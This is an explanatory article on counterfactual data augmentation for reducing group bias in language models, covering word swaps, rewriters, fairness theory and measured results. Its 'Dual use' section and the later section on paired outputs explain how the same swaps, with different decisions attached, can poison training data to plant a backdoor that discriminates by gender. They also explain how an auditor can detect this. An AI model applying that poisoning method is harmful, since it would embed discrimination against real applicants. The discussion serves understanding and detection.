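# Counterfactual data augmentation: teaching a model to ignore a group attribute or to act on it

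## What counterfactual data augmentation is

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) is a technique for preparing a machine-learning model's training data. A developer copies a training example, changes one attribute of the person or group it mentions (gender, race, religion, age, or a name that signals one of these), leaves the rest of the text alone, and adds the altered copy to the training set. Researchers in natural language processing adopted it as a remedy for gender bias. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) attributes its wide use to how simple it is to carry out.

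Suppose a bank is training a model on past loan requests. In one request, a 34-year-old man with a steady salary asks to borrow $10,000 for a car, and the recorded decision is "approve". The developer writes a copy in which the applicant is a woman, keeping the age, salary, loan amount and car the same. The two requests are a counterfactual pair, meaning two prompts that differ only in the value of one attribute.

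The developer still has to attach a decision to the new request. If the decision is also "approve", the two requests form a same-output pair, and across many such pairs the applicant's gender doesn't help the model predict the decision. If it is "reject", they form a different-output pair. Across many of those, gender is the only thing in the text that separates the approvals from the rejections, so the model learns to use it, even though the prompts are identical to those in the same-output dataset.

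The trained model may show attribute-conditional behavior, meaning that its behavior changes when the attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. If swapping the attribute makes no substantive difference to the output, the model shows counterfactual invariance.

### The definition, and what it assumes

The formal definition comes from Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. Let D be a dataset of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y the correct output for it. Let c be an "intervention", a function that rewrites an input by swapping the attribute. In the simplest case c replaces every gendered word with its opposite, "he" with "she" and "king" with "queen". The augmented dataset is then

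D/c = D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}

The augmented dataset keeps every original example and, for each one, adds a second example that pairs the input rewritten by c with the original output y.

Lu and colleagues worked partly on coreference resolution, the task of deciding which words in a text refer to the same person. In "The doctor ran because he is late", the word "he" refers to the doctor. Changing "he" to "she" doesn't alter this, so the original answer is still correct. A model may link "doctor" to "he" more readily than to "she". Training it on both versions of each sentence gives it equal numbers of examples of each link, and in their experiments this reduced the bias with little or no loss of accuracy.

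But the formula doesn't guarantee that y is the right answer for c(x), because nobody has judged the new example. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this for coreference, where they assume that the labels stay the same as long as the swapped sentences are properly formed. That is about as safe as such an assumption gets, since the structure of the sentence determines what the pronoun refers to. In the loan example, copying "approve" onto the woman's request expresses the developer's view that gender is no reason to decide differently. It is a good view, but the data don't establish it. For some prompts the copied answer would be wrong, as with a medical question whose answer depends on the patient's sex. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, use the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for pairs that should get different outputs.

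The same difficulty arises outside work on bias. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) treats determining the true label of a machine-edited example as the method's core problem. It warns that assuming edits never change the label can produce an incorrect dataset, which might hurt accuracy.

For models that write text, "the same y" also needs a looser reading, in which the two responses only have to match in substance. A reply to the woman's request may open with "Dear Ms." and a reply to the man's with "Dear Mr." without counting as a different decision.

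### The other kind of counterfactual training data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used the word "counterfactual" a year after Lu and colleagues, but for training data that works almost in reverse. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, they hired crowd workers to edit texts so that the label changed. A worker given a negative movie review, for example, had to make it positive, keep it coherent and change nothing unnecessary. One worker turned the "worst" scene in a sports movie into the "wildest" and raised the rating from three stars to eight. The work was slower than a dictionary swap. A review took about five minutes in the pilot tests, and workers earned 65 cents per revision.

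The edits were meant to keep models from learning accidental patterns. If most of the horror films in a dataset have bad reviews, a model may treat the word "horror" as a sign of a bad review. After the edit, the same horror film appears once with a negative label and once with a positive one, so only the words that the worker changed distinguish the two labels. Models trained on both the originals and the revisions relied less on genre.

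Lu and colleagues edit words that should not affect the label and keep the label the same, which teaches a model to ignore those words. Kaushik and colleagues edit words that should affect the label and change the label too, so the model learns to rely on them. Someone again has to decide which words should affect the label before the data exists.

Label-changing edits can cause problems when they change words for groups of people. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested detectors of sexism and hate speech on harmless sentences that contain identity terms or gendered words. Detectors trained on label-changing edits wrongly flagged more of these sentences than detectors trained on the unedited data. The effect was strongest when the edits had targeted the features that define sexism or hate speech. The models had probably learned to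 react to identity terms and gendered words regardless of how the sentence used them.

The term is now used both for edits that keep the label and for edits that change it. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) have a language model rewrite a text repeatedly, with feedback after each failure, until a classifier changes its prediction. They call training on the results "counterfactual data augmentation (CDA)", the same name and abbreviation that Lu and colleagues gave to attribute swaps with fixed labels. Readers therefore have to check whether the edits in a paper change the label. In work on social bias, the term usually still has Lu and colleagues' meaning.

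### Changing a word and changing a person

Behind the swaps stands an idea of fairness that is older than CDA and stricter in some ways. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Formally, a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with attribute A = a and other features X = x, and for every possible output y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

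P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received with the attribute set to a′. Computing it requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing what influences what. We first infer from the known facts what the person's unobserved background traits probably are, then set the attribute to a′, and finally recompute everything the attribute influences and read off the prediction.

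The third step makes this different from a word swap, and an example from Kusner and colleagues shows how different. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a toy version, a driver's taste for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness, which the insurer cannot see.

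Take an insurer that sets premiums by X alone and never records race. A group member with U = 2 has X = 3. In the other group the same driver would have had X = 2 and a lower premium, so the pricing is counterfactually unfair. A second insurer sets premiums by X − A. It uses race openly, but X − A is just U, and U would have been the same in either group, so this pricing is fair. (Kusner and colleagues show that, in a linear model, ordinary regression on both race and car color amounts to the same thing.)

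The word swap changes the entry for race in the customer's file and leaves the car as it is. This changes the second insurer's premium but not the first's, so the result for each insurer differs from that of the other test.

Later summaries often blur the difference. For example, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) illustrates counterfactual fairness with a loan decision that stays the same when the applicant's race or gender is changed and all other attributes are held constant. This example fits the word swap better than the original definition, which holds constant only what does not causally depend on the attribute.

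In the bank example, the woman in the copied request has the man's salary. If women in the bank's real data earn less, for reasons that include past discrimination, a model can treat every counterfactual pair alike and still turn down more women. Counterfactual fairness is a stronger requirement. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies it must also satisfy demographic parity, meaning that each group receives favorable decisions at the same rate. A rejoinder, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), disputes this. CDA does not guarantee demographic parity, because it ensures at most that certain words make no difference to the model's decision.

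### Can race change while all else stays the same?

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to this whole family of ideas. She rejects the idea that one can detect discrimination by comparing "otherwise identical" people who differ only in race. Her objection goes deeper than the practical problem that no experimenter can change someone's race, which researchers have long worked around by sending employers matched résumés under different names. In the best-known study of this kind, résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) use that study as their main example in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*.

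Kohler-Hausmann objects that the two résumés are not identical apart from race, and could not be. Like most scholars of the subject, she holds that race is a product of social history, not a biological trait added to an otherwise neutral person. If so, signs of race on a résumé change the meaning of the rest of it. For example, segregation left many Black neighborhoods with worse schools, so an employer may read the same high school diploma differently on the two résumés. A researcher could give the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known white school, but that history is unusual, and the employer may read something into it too. Kohler-Hausmann still thinks such studies are valuable, but she thinks they reveal discrimination because we already judge that these applicants deserve the same answer, not because the design has isolated race.

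Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the argument to algorithms and conclude that counterfactual methods can require an incoherent theory of what social categories are.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends causal methods by pointing out that the résumé studies change a signal of race, the name, rather than race itself, and that this is enough to test how an employer responds to it. Mossé and colleagues offer a different defense. They treat race as a higher-level description of many lower-level facts, much as "red" is a higher-level description of crimson and scarlet. Changing a thing from red to blue also changes its shade, and this poses no puzzle. On their account, changing race likewise means changing some of the facts that make it up, and the researcher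 has to state which ones so that others can dispute the choice.

In CDA, replacing "he" with "she", or one name with another, is a well-defined edit whatever race and gender turn out to be. Garg and colleagues defend their method on this ground, since they alter identity words in a text, not anyone's identity. The objection does count against describing the copy as the same applicant, only Black. If the letter mentions a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, and c swaps only first names, the copy pairs a white-sounding name with Howard. Someone chose the list of words that carry the attribute and left the rest as "everything else", and training on the augmented data teaches a model to ignore the words on that list.

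### Dual use

Weapons experts call a technology dual-use when it has both peaceful and military applications. The two uses of CDA are unusually close because the same operation, swapping the attribute, can remove discrimination from a model or introduce it. The outputs attached to the pairs determine which happens. Describing the harmful case requires four more terms.

Poisoning means placing examples in training data to change what the trained model does. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the word more broadly to include tampering with the training process itself. A backdoor is trained behavior that appears only when a particular feature, called the trigger, is in the input. In NIST's image-recognition example, the trigger is a small square of white pixels, and the model gives any picture containing it the label the attacker chose.

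A group attribute is an unusual backdoor trigger. According to NIST, a backdoor attacker needs to control both the training data and later inputs, because someone has to insert the white square. NIST's glossary adds that a trigger must be rare in normal use to avoid arousing suspicion. A woman's name on a loan request is common, and the attacker doesn't need to insert it, because applicants would set off the backdoor themselves every day without knowing it existed. Such frequent triggering should also make the damage easier to notice, at least for anyone who compares outcomes by gender.

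A data audit examines a training set to find what it would teach a model. The prompts in the bank's dataset are the same in a repair and an attack, so to tell them apart an auditor has to match each request with its twin and compare the decisions. If the decisions differ, the auditor still has to look closer, because a difference that would be alarming in the loan data might be correct in a set of medical questions.

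## How swapped text is produced and how far it reduces bias

A developer can change a man to a woman in one loan request by hand, but training sets run to millions of sentences, so a program has to do the swapping, and programs make mistakes that a person would not. Since 2018, researchers have moved from using lists of word pairs to using large language models to swap text, and have measured how much bias remains in models trained on the swapped text.

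The developer also has to decide whether to keep the original text. Two-sided augmentation, which Lu and colleagues' formula describes, puts both the original and the swapped copy in the training set. One-sided augmentation includes only the copy, as Parihar, Parde and colleagues explain in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026). This keeps the dataset from doubling in size, but the training set then never contains both halves of a counterfactual pair, such as the same request from a man and from a woman.

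### Word lists

Lu and colleagues compiled their list of word pairs by hand, from "he" and "she" to "stags" and "hinds". "Her" can correspond to either "him" or "his", so "her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him". The grammar-aware version of their method chooses the right pronoun using part-of-speech tags, which mark each word's grammatical role. It also leaves a gendered word unchanged when the word refers to someone with a name, because otherwise Queen Elizabeth would become King Elizabeth.

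Swapping words from a list doesn't check whether the new sentence is true. For example, "She has hot flashes because of menopause" becomes "He has hot flashes because of menopause", which is grammatical but true of very few men. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, point out that words like "uterus" and "breastfeed" aren't suited to pairing. They also object to pairing "manager" with "manageress", because this treats the now neutral word "manager" as male.

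Even so, the swaps worked rather well. To measure bias, Lu and colleagues wrote 20 template sentences such as "The [occupation] ran because he was late", filled in about sixty occupations, and made a "she" version of each sentence. For each occupation o they then computed

bias(o) = average over templates of (score with "he" − score with "she")

where the score is the strength with which a coreference model links the pronoun to the occupation. Averaging the size of bias(o) over all occupations, and ignoring its sign, gives a single figure for the model. This is one way to measure the counterfactual gap, the average difference between a model's outputs on the two prompts of a pair. (CDA tries to shrink the gap by changing the data, while some other methods add a penalty for it during training.)

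The training set held 2,408 documents. A model trained on the originals had a bias of 3.00, and one trained with grammar-aware swaps had a bias of 1.03. F1, a standard measure of accuracy, rose from 67.20 to 67.40. An older method removes gender from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Alone, it reduced bias only to 2.03. Combined with counterfactual data augmentation, it reduced bias to 0.51, a cut of 83 percent, with F1 at 67.10.

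Combining CDA with another debiasing method didn't always reduce bias further. In a second coreference model, CDA alone cut the bias from 2.95 to 0.93. When Lu and colleagues also debiased that model's embeddings after training, the bias reversed, leaving a gap of 2.03 in favor of "she".

They also trained a small language model on Wikipedia text. The crude list cut its bias by 85 percent, compared with 46 percent for the grammar-aware version. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts unseen text less well, rose only slightly, from 83.39 to 83.63 with the crude list and to 84.03 with the grammar-aware version. Part of the crude list's advantage probably comes from the test, which used the same crude swap to build its sentence pairs. The rule about names may explain more of it, since Wikipedia mentions many people by name and the grammar-aware version leaves their pronouns unchanged.

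### Names

Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue that leaving gendered words unswapped when they refer to a named person can make bias worse. They give the example "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive". Because "he" refers to Tom, the grammar-aware program copies the passage unchanged. A training set that includes both the original and the copy then links "he" to "executive" twice instead of once.

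They therefore swap first names as well. Using US Social Security records, they paired the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender, matching each name with one about as common and as strongly tied to its gender. If they had matched on frequency alone, "Taylor", which both men and women use, might have been paired with "John", and some male Taylors would have become male Johns. Matching on strength of gender association alone could have paired "James" with the much rarer "Sybil", which would then appear mostly in sentences that used to be about James and become a new marker of masculine contexts.

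Hall Maudslay and colleagues also stopped duplicating text. A duplicated corpus has odd statistics (nearly every word occurs an even number of times), so they replaced each document with its swapped version with a probability of one half. The resulting corpus mixes original and swapped documents and stays the same size. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, note that nobody had shown empirically that the odd statistics do any harm.

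Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested name swapping on indirect gender bias as well as direct links, such as the one between "he" and "engineer". Words like "football" and "business" may be close together in a set of embeddings only because both are associated with masculine words. To measure this indirect bias, the researchers took the 1,000 most gender-biased words in embeddings trained on untreated text and checked whether those words still formed a male and a female cluster after treatment. With name swapping, the purity of the clusters dropped by 58 percent on a news corpus and 39 percent on Wikipedia, an average of 49 percent. No method without name swapping did as well. But plenty of gender information remained. On Wikipedia, a classifier trained on the treated embeddings could still sort previously biased words by gender with 88.9 percent accuracy.

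### Grammatical gender

All of this was in English, where few words change form with gender. In Spanish, a list that swaps only the noun produces ungrammatical sentences, because articles and adjectives have to agree with the noun. For example, "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) has to become "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta".

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, built a program that works in four steps. It analyzes the sentence's grammar, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must now change, and writes those words in their new forms. For the third step it assigns a probability to every possible sequence m of grammatical tags (masculine singular, feminine plural and so on):

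Pr(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

T is the tree of grammatical links in the sentence, and p lists the parts of speech. The product runs over the links, each joining a word i to a word j in a relation ℓ, such as adjective to noun. ψ is high when the tags of two linked words agree as the language requires. φ is higher when a word keeps its original tag, so the program changes as little as it can.

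Native speakers prepared 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences to test the program. It got about 90 percent of the Spanish word forms right and 87 percent of the Hebrew ones, but these figures are high partly because most words in a sentence don't need to change. Of the words that did, it found about three quarters in Spanish and under two thirds in Hebrew. It had particular trouble with words joined by "and". In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), it may make "ingeniero" feminine but leave "escritor" masculine, because nothing in the grammar shows that both words refer to the same person.

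Although the swaps were imperfect, augmentation reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, with no loss of grammaticality. Zmigrod and colleagues measured stereotyping by comparing how likely a language model was to begin a sentence with "the good male engineer" or "the good female engineer", and did the same for other nouns and adjectives.

### Trained rewriters

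Word lists also fail when a word has two meanings or is missing from the list. When Tokpo and Calders ran Hall Maudslay and colleagues' dictionary on online biographies, it changed a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" to a man's "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The dictionary also lacked "herself", so a biography of a programmer named Laura became one of Anthony, who discovered his passion "after teaching herself some Python".

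A model trained on good rewrites can use context to avoid such mistakes. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) paid 524 crowd workers to rewrite passages. Their dataset, PANDA, covers gender, race and age and contains 98,583 passages, each paired with a human rewrite. Qian and colleagues used it to train a rewriter that takes a passage, a word in it and a target attribute, and returns the passage adjusted to match. Given "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her", it changed the first woman into a man and left the friend female. One rule-based tool wrote "kiss him friends cheek", and another changed nothing.

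Like a word list, the rewriter does not keep text factually accurate. It turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about a King Victor, who complains to the prime minister about living with his mother. Qian and colleagues accept such inventions in principle but warn that the method may not suit tasks like detecting misinformation.

RoBERTa is a widely used language model from 2019, and FairBERTa is a new model trained on a rewritten version of RoBERTa's training data. The augmentation was one-sided, so the amount of text stayed the same. The HolisticBias benchmark measures how often a model treats two descriptions of people significantly differently. With 16 gigabytes of training text, the share of such cases fell from 36.1 percent for RoBERTa to 19.9 percent for FairBERTa on gender, from 27.3 to 23.8 percent on race and from 42.9 to 38.9 percent on age. With 160 gigabytes, the share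 fell less on gender (from 40.6 to 35.7 percent), barely fell on race and rose on age (from 36.4 to 41.7 percent).

A second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model finds a stereotyped sentence more probable than a less stereotyped one, so the ideal score is 50 percent. On age, the smaller FairBERTa scored 63.2 percent, much worse than its counterpart's 50.6. Qian and colleagues suggest that age is hard because English expresses it in so many ways, from "I am a child" to "I was born 25 years ago". Accuracy on ordinary language tasks stayed within 0.4 percentage points on average.

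They also used the rewriter when fine-tuning pretrained models for particular tasks, keeping each example's original label. For RoBERTa, the share of predictions that changed when the rewriter altered the input fell from 4.66 to 3.23 percent. But the same rewriter produced both the training text and the test, so the improvement may not extend to edits made by other means.

Tokpo and Calders did not use crowd workers. They started with the dictionary's flawed output, then used one language model to blank out words that looked out of place and another to fill the gaps. A classifier then removed passages whose gender hadn't changed. They trained a generator on the cleaned pairs, along with a second network that penalized it whenever its output kept the original gender. A generator trained on the raw dictionary output changed the gender of only 66 percent of the biographies, compared with 99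 percent for the full method.

The generator's more fluent text reduced bias little more than the dictionary's did. Tokpo and Calders trained classifiers to sort biographies into male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, using data they had deliberately skewed. Without augmentation, the rate of correct positive predictions differed between men and women by 0.105. The generator cut this gap to 0.043, and the dictionary with name swaps cut it to 0.045. When the task was to detect toxicity in online comments, the gap was smaller with the dictionary (0.021) than with the generator (0.039).

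The generator also changed words that have nothing to do with gender. In one biography, the cookbook title "Eat This Again" became "Eat That Again", which hardly matters. In another, Amy's Bachelor of Nursing became Frank's Master of Nursing, which gave the man a higher degree in a dataset meant to remove gender bias.

### Large language models as writers and checkers

Parihar and colleagues argue that swapped text tends to differ from the text a model first learned from, and that fine-tuning on it can damage the model's language ability. Their method, Context-CDA, starts with an ordinary word swap, then uses a larger model, Llama 3 8B, to rephrase the sentence with more context.

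The results may be too complicated for the small model that is to learn from them, so Context-CDA filters them by semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty about meaning. For each swapped text x, a model produces several rephrasings, and a program sorts them into groups C₁, C₂ and so on, whose members all mean the same thing. The entropy is then

SE(x) ≈ −(1/|C|) Σⱼ log p(Cⱼ | x)

where |C| is the number of groups and p(Cⱼ | x) is the total probability of the rephrasings in group j. If all the rephrasings agree in meaning, the entropy is close to zero. Context-CDA discards the 30 percent of texts with the highest entropy and fine-tunes on the rest.

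Parihar and colleagues tested five models, including BERT and GPT-2, which date from 2018 and 2019. Plain CDA damaged BERT, reducing how often it preferred a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one from 79.87 to 68.41 percent. Context-CDA kept this rate at 78.67 percent. The effect on bias was much smaller. BERT chose the stereotyped continuation 59.95 percent of the time before treatment, 58.55 percent after plain CDA and 57.75 percent after Context-CDA, where 50 percent would be neutral. GPT-2 improved more, from 63.17 percent to 57.34 with plain CDA and 56.13 with Context-CDA. On a test with job biographies, the two methods did about equally well.

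So the richer text mainly helps by preserving the model's language ability. Even this benefit may be slightly overstated, because Parihar and colleagues tried cutoffs of 20, 30 and 40 percent and chose 30 based on the same benchmarks.

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, use a large language model mostly as a checker. Their program skips sentences that contain a year or a political or historical keyword, so it would usually leave a sentence about Queen Victoria's reign unchanged. The model picks most of the replacement words, then checks whether the new sentence is grammatical and factually sound. Its instructions include "The man is pregnant" as an example to reject, which suggests it should also reject the menopause sentence.

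They compared this with plain word swapping on a 50-million-token sample of news, web text and Wikipedia. Both methods were one-sided, replacing only words for the group that appeared most often in the data. A human judge then looked at 100 sentences per method and attribute.

| Attribute | Correct decisions, plain swaps | Correct decisions, checked swaps | Drop in imbalance, plain swaps | Drop in imbalance, checked swaps |
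|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 44% | 63% |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 85% | 6% |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 47% | 7% |

"Imbalance" here means how far the data are from mentioning each group equally often. The checked program also got credit for correctly leaving a sentence unchanged, so part of its lead comes from making fewer changes. For age and religion, it made so few changes that the imbalance hardly decreased.

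Görge and colleagues convincingly explain the gap between gender and the other attributes by noting that English puts a gendered pronoun in almost any sentence about a person, whether or not gender is relevant, while writers rarely mention someone's religion unless it matters to the story. One sentence in their data concerns a teacher whom a Catholic school reportedly fired after she named her female partner in an obituary. The checked program changed the school to a Hindu one, which attributed the incident to a different religion. The checker's guidance was also questionable here, since the instructions for choosing words recommend "The Jewish monk meditated daily" as a natural replacement for a sentence about a Buddhist monk.

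### Results on newer models

Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three more recent models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on data balanced for gender. They also fine-tuned each model on the same kind of text without any debiasing, a comparison that many earlier studies had left out. This makes it possible to separate the effect of the swaps from that of further training.

For the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning alone accounted for most of the improvement. The untreated model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 64.1 percent of CrowS-Pairs cases. Fine-tuning on the original text lowered this to 60.3 percent, while plain swaps lowered it only to 63.1 percent and checked swaps to 62.5 percent. On a benchmark built from Reddit conversations, where zero means no bias, the untreated model scored −4.75, the one fine-tuned on original text −1.16, and the two trained on swapped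 text −1.41 and −1.55. Fine-tuning also explains the drop in accuracy on a test of common sense, which fell from 60.0 to 53.6 percent with the original text and marginally less with swapped text.

These results weaken any claim based on comparing a fine-tuned model with an untouched one. Parihar and colleagues' comparison of Context-CDA with plain CDA still holds, but they did not report a model fine-tuned on unswapped news text, so some of the drop from the untreated baseline may not come from swapping. Lu and colleagues' coreference result is less vulnerable to this problem because they trained the model both with and without the swapped copies.

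To test the effect of the swaps, Görge and colleagues had the models complete phrases such as "The engineer is a" and "The nurse is a", and measured how far the completions leaned toward one gender on a scale from 0 to 0.5. For stereotypically male jobs, checked swaps reduced Llama 3.1 8B's lean toward men from 0.29 to 0.03, while fine-tuning on the original text left it in place. But for stereotypically female jobs, the lean toward women grew from 0.21 to 0.24 with checked swaps and to 0.35 with plain swaps. Görge and colleagues attribute this increase to the one-sided swaps and to their removal of strongly stereotyped sentences. Their program changed men to women in the text but never the reverse, so the models saw more female engineers but no additional male nurses.

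### What a clumsy swap leaves behind

An ideal swap changes only the attribute, so anything the model learns from the difference between the paired outputs must be tied to that attribute. A clumsy swap also adds a second cue, such as broken grammar or the rewriter's style, that marks the text as a copy.

Suppose the bank approved 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and nothing else in the requests explains the difference. Two-sided augmentation with copied decisions produces 200 requests from men and 200 from women, with 120 approvals in each group. Gender alone no longer helps predict the decision. But if the copies are recognizable, approval rates are still 80 percent for men and 40 percent for women among the natural-sounding requests, and the reverse among the odd-sounding ones. A model can then fit the data better by learning both patterns. Real applicants send natural-sounding requests,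 so such a model would still favor men.

None of these experiments tested whether models do this, though Hall Maudslay and colleagues' worry about James and Sybil is a version of the same problem. Some evidence suggests that a model could tell the copies from the originals. Tokpo and Calders found that their original online comments had an average perplexity of 100.8, compared with 109.5 for the dictionary's copies and 92.8 for the generator's. The dictionary had made the comments less fluent, and the generator had made them more fluent. These averages don't show that a model could recognize any single copy.

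Awkward wording introduced by swapping is just as much of a problem when the outputs are meant to differ. If every woman's request in a poisoned dataset is an awkward copy marked "reject", awkwardness predicts the decision as well as gender does, and the model may learn to reject awkward writing instead of women. The same problem would undermine a legitimate medical dataset meant to teach different answers for men and women. It can also mislead an auditor, because test prompts from the same swap program would have the same awkwardness and could show discrimination that women who write their own requests never encounter.

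## Why the paired outputs decide what the model learns

The bank approved 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Statisticians often express such a gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of approvals to rejections. The men's log-odds are ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39 and the women's are ln(40/60) ≈ −0.41, a gap of about 1.79. The gap would be zero if the bank approved men and women at the same rate.

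Now the developer adds a copy of each request with the applicant's gender swapped. That makes 400 prompts, half from men and half from women. What the model learns depends on the decision the developer attaches to each prompt.

| Dataset | Men approved | Women approved | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.79 |
| Swapped copies alone, decisions kept | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | −1.79 |
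| Originals and copies, decisions kept | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0 |
| Originals and copies, every man approved and every woman rejected | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | Infinite |

The datasets in the last two rows contain the same 400 prompts. Many fairness checks count how often each group appears, and both datasets pass because each has a 50–50 split. The overall approval rates also give little warning, at 60 percent in one dataset and 50 percent in the other. Only comparing decisions by gender distinguishes the repaired dataset from the discriminatory one.

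The second row shows that one-sided augmentation, in which a developer swaps every request and discards the originals, reverses the gap instead of removing it. Swapping each request with probability one half, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues did with documents, avoids this on average.

### What a single pair adds

Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, lets us trace what a model learns from each pair. The model multiplies each feature of a request by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of approval. Training adjusts the weights to bring these probabilities closer to the recorded decisions.

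Let yₘ and y_w be the decisions on the man's and the woman's version of a request, with 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject", and let pₘ and p_w be the model's current probabilities. If we code men as +1 and women as −1, the pair moves the gender weight in proportion to

(yₘ − y_w) − (pₘ − p_w)

In a same-output pair the two decisions cancel, leaving −(pₘ − p_w), so the pair pushes any gap between the model's predictions for the two versions toward zero. If the man's version has "approve" and the woman's has "reject", the expression is 1 − (pₘ − p_w), which stays positive until the model is certain to approve the man and reject the woman.

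The outputs also determine what the model learns about everything else. Both versions mention the same salary x, so the pair moves the salary weight in proportion to

x · [(yₘ + y_w) − (pₘ + p_w)]

In same-output pairs, yₘ + y_w is 2 for some requests and 0 for others, so the model can learn which salaries tend to get loans. In different-output pairs, the sum is always 1 because each pair has one approval and one rejection for the same salary, so salary doesn't predict the decision. A model trained on the last dataset in the table therefore learns to use gender and disregard the applicant's finances.

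Both halves of the pair matter because a model trained only on the rejected women could fit the data just as well by rejecting everyone. Similarly, in the regression model of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), training on poisoned examples alone links the unwanted behavior to the task instead of the trigger.

### Why a few pairs can be enough

In ordinary loan data, men and women also differ in salary, debts and much else. Some of these differences can bias a comparison between the groups, and even when they average out, they add noise. Pairs remove both problems because the two versions have the same salary and debts.

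The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose the outcomes in each group have variance s². If we compare the average outcome of n men with that of n unrelated women, the estimated effect of gender has variance

s²/n + s²/n = 2s²/n

With n pairs, the outcomes of the two versions tend to rise and fall together. If their correlation is r, the shared part cancels when we subtract one from the other, and the variance is

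2s²(1 − r)/n

At r = 0.9, this variance is a tenth of the unmatched variance, so a tenth as many examples give the same precision. If the bank approves 60 percent of each group, s² is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An estimate from 100 unrelated men and 100 unrelated women then has a standard error of 6.9 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for 100 pairs. The unmatched comparison would need 1,000 men and 1,000 women to be as precise as the 100 pairs.

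Medical researchers use the same formula to plan trials. *Geographic pair matching in large-scale cluster randomized trials* (Arnold, Rerolle and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed two trials of child health programs in Bangladesh and Kenya that had compared neighboring groups of households. The outcomes of neighboring groups had correlations of 0.05 to 0.70, depending on what the trial measured. Without matching, the trials would have needed 1.1 to 3.3 times as many groups to be as precise, close to the 1/(1 − r) that the formula predicts. Two loan requests that differ in one word should usually be far more alike than two neighboring groups of households.

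If the developer copies the decisions, r is 1 and the variance is zero, so the estimated effect of gender is exactly zero however many pairs there are. The dataset that approves every man and rejects every woman has no noise either. The formula is therefore most useful for cases in between, such as when loan officers judge the two versions separately and don't always agree.

The formula assumes a statistical model that estimates the effect by averaging differences over independent pairs. A neural network, however, starts with whatever it learned in earlier training, may process the two halves of a pair thousands of steps apart, and can memorize examples without using the feature that separates them. The formula gives a reason to expect pairs to be efficient, but the factor of ten is not a forecast for a particular network.

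Some direct evidence comes from neural networks, though the edits changed relevant words, not group attributes. In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to imitate larger ones on tasks such as judging movie reviews. One small model received k original examples. Another received k/2 originals and, for each, a copy edited just enough to reverse the large model's classification, as when "I loved the movie" becomes "I hated the movie". With eight examples in total, pairs raised accuracy on IMDB reviews from 76.0 to 86.1 percent. With 512 examples, the advantage disappeared (91.3 percent with pairs and 91.4 without).

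Hamman and colleagues' explanation of the gain differs from the one based on the variance formula. In logistic regression, how informative an example is about the weights depends on p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one of the labels. This product is 0.25 for a borderline case, where p is 0.5, and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Small edits that reverse the predicted label produce borderline cases, so these examples are more informative. The small models also learned from the large model's probabilities, not only its labels, and the gains shrank considerably without those probabilities. The ten-point improvement therefore doesn't measure the effect of pairing alone.

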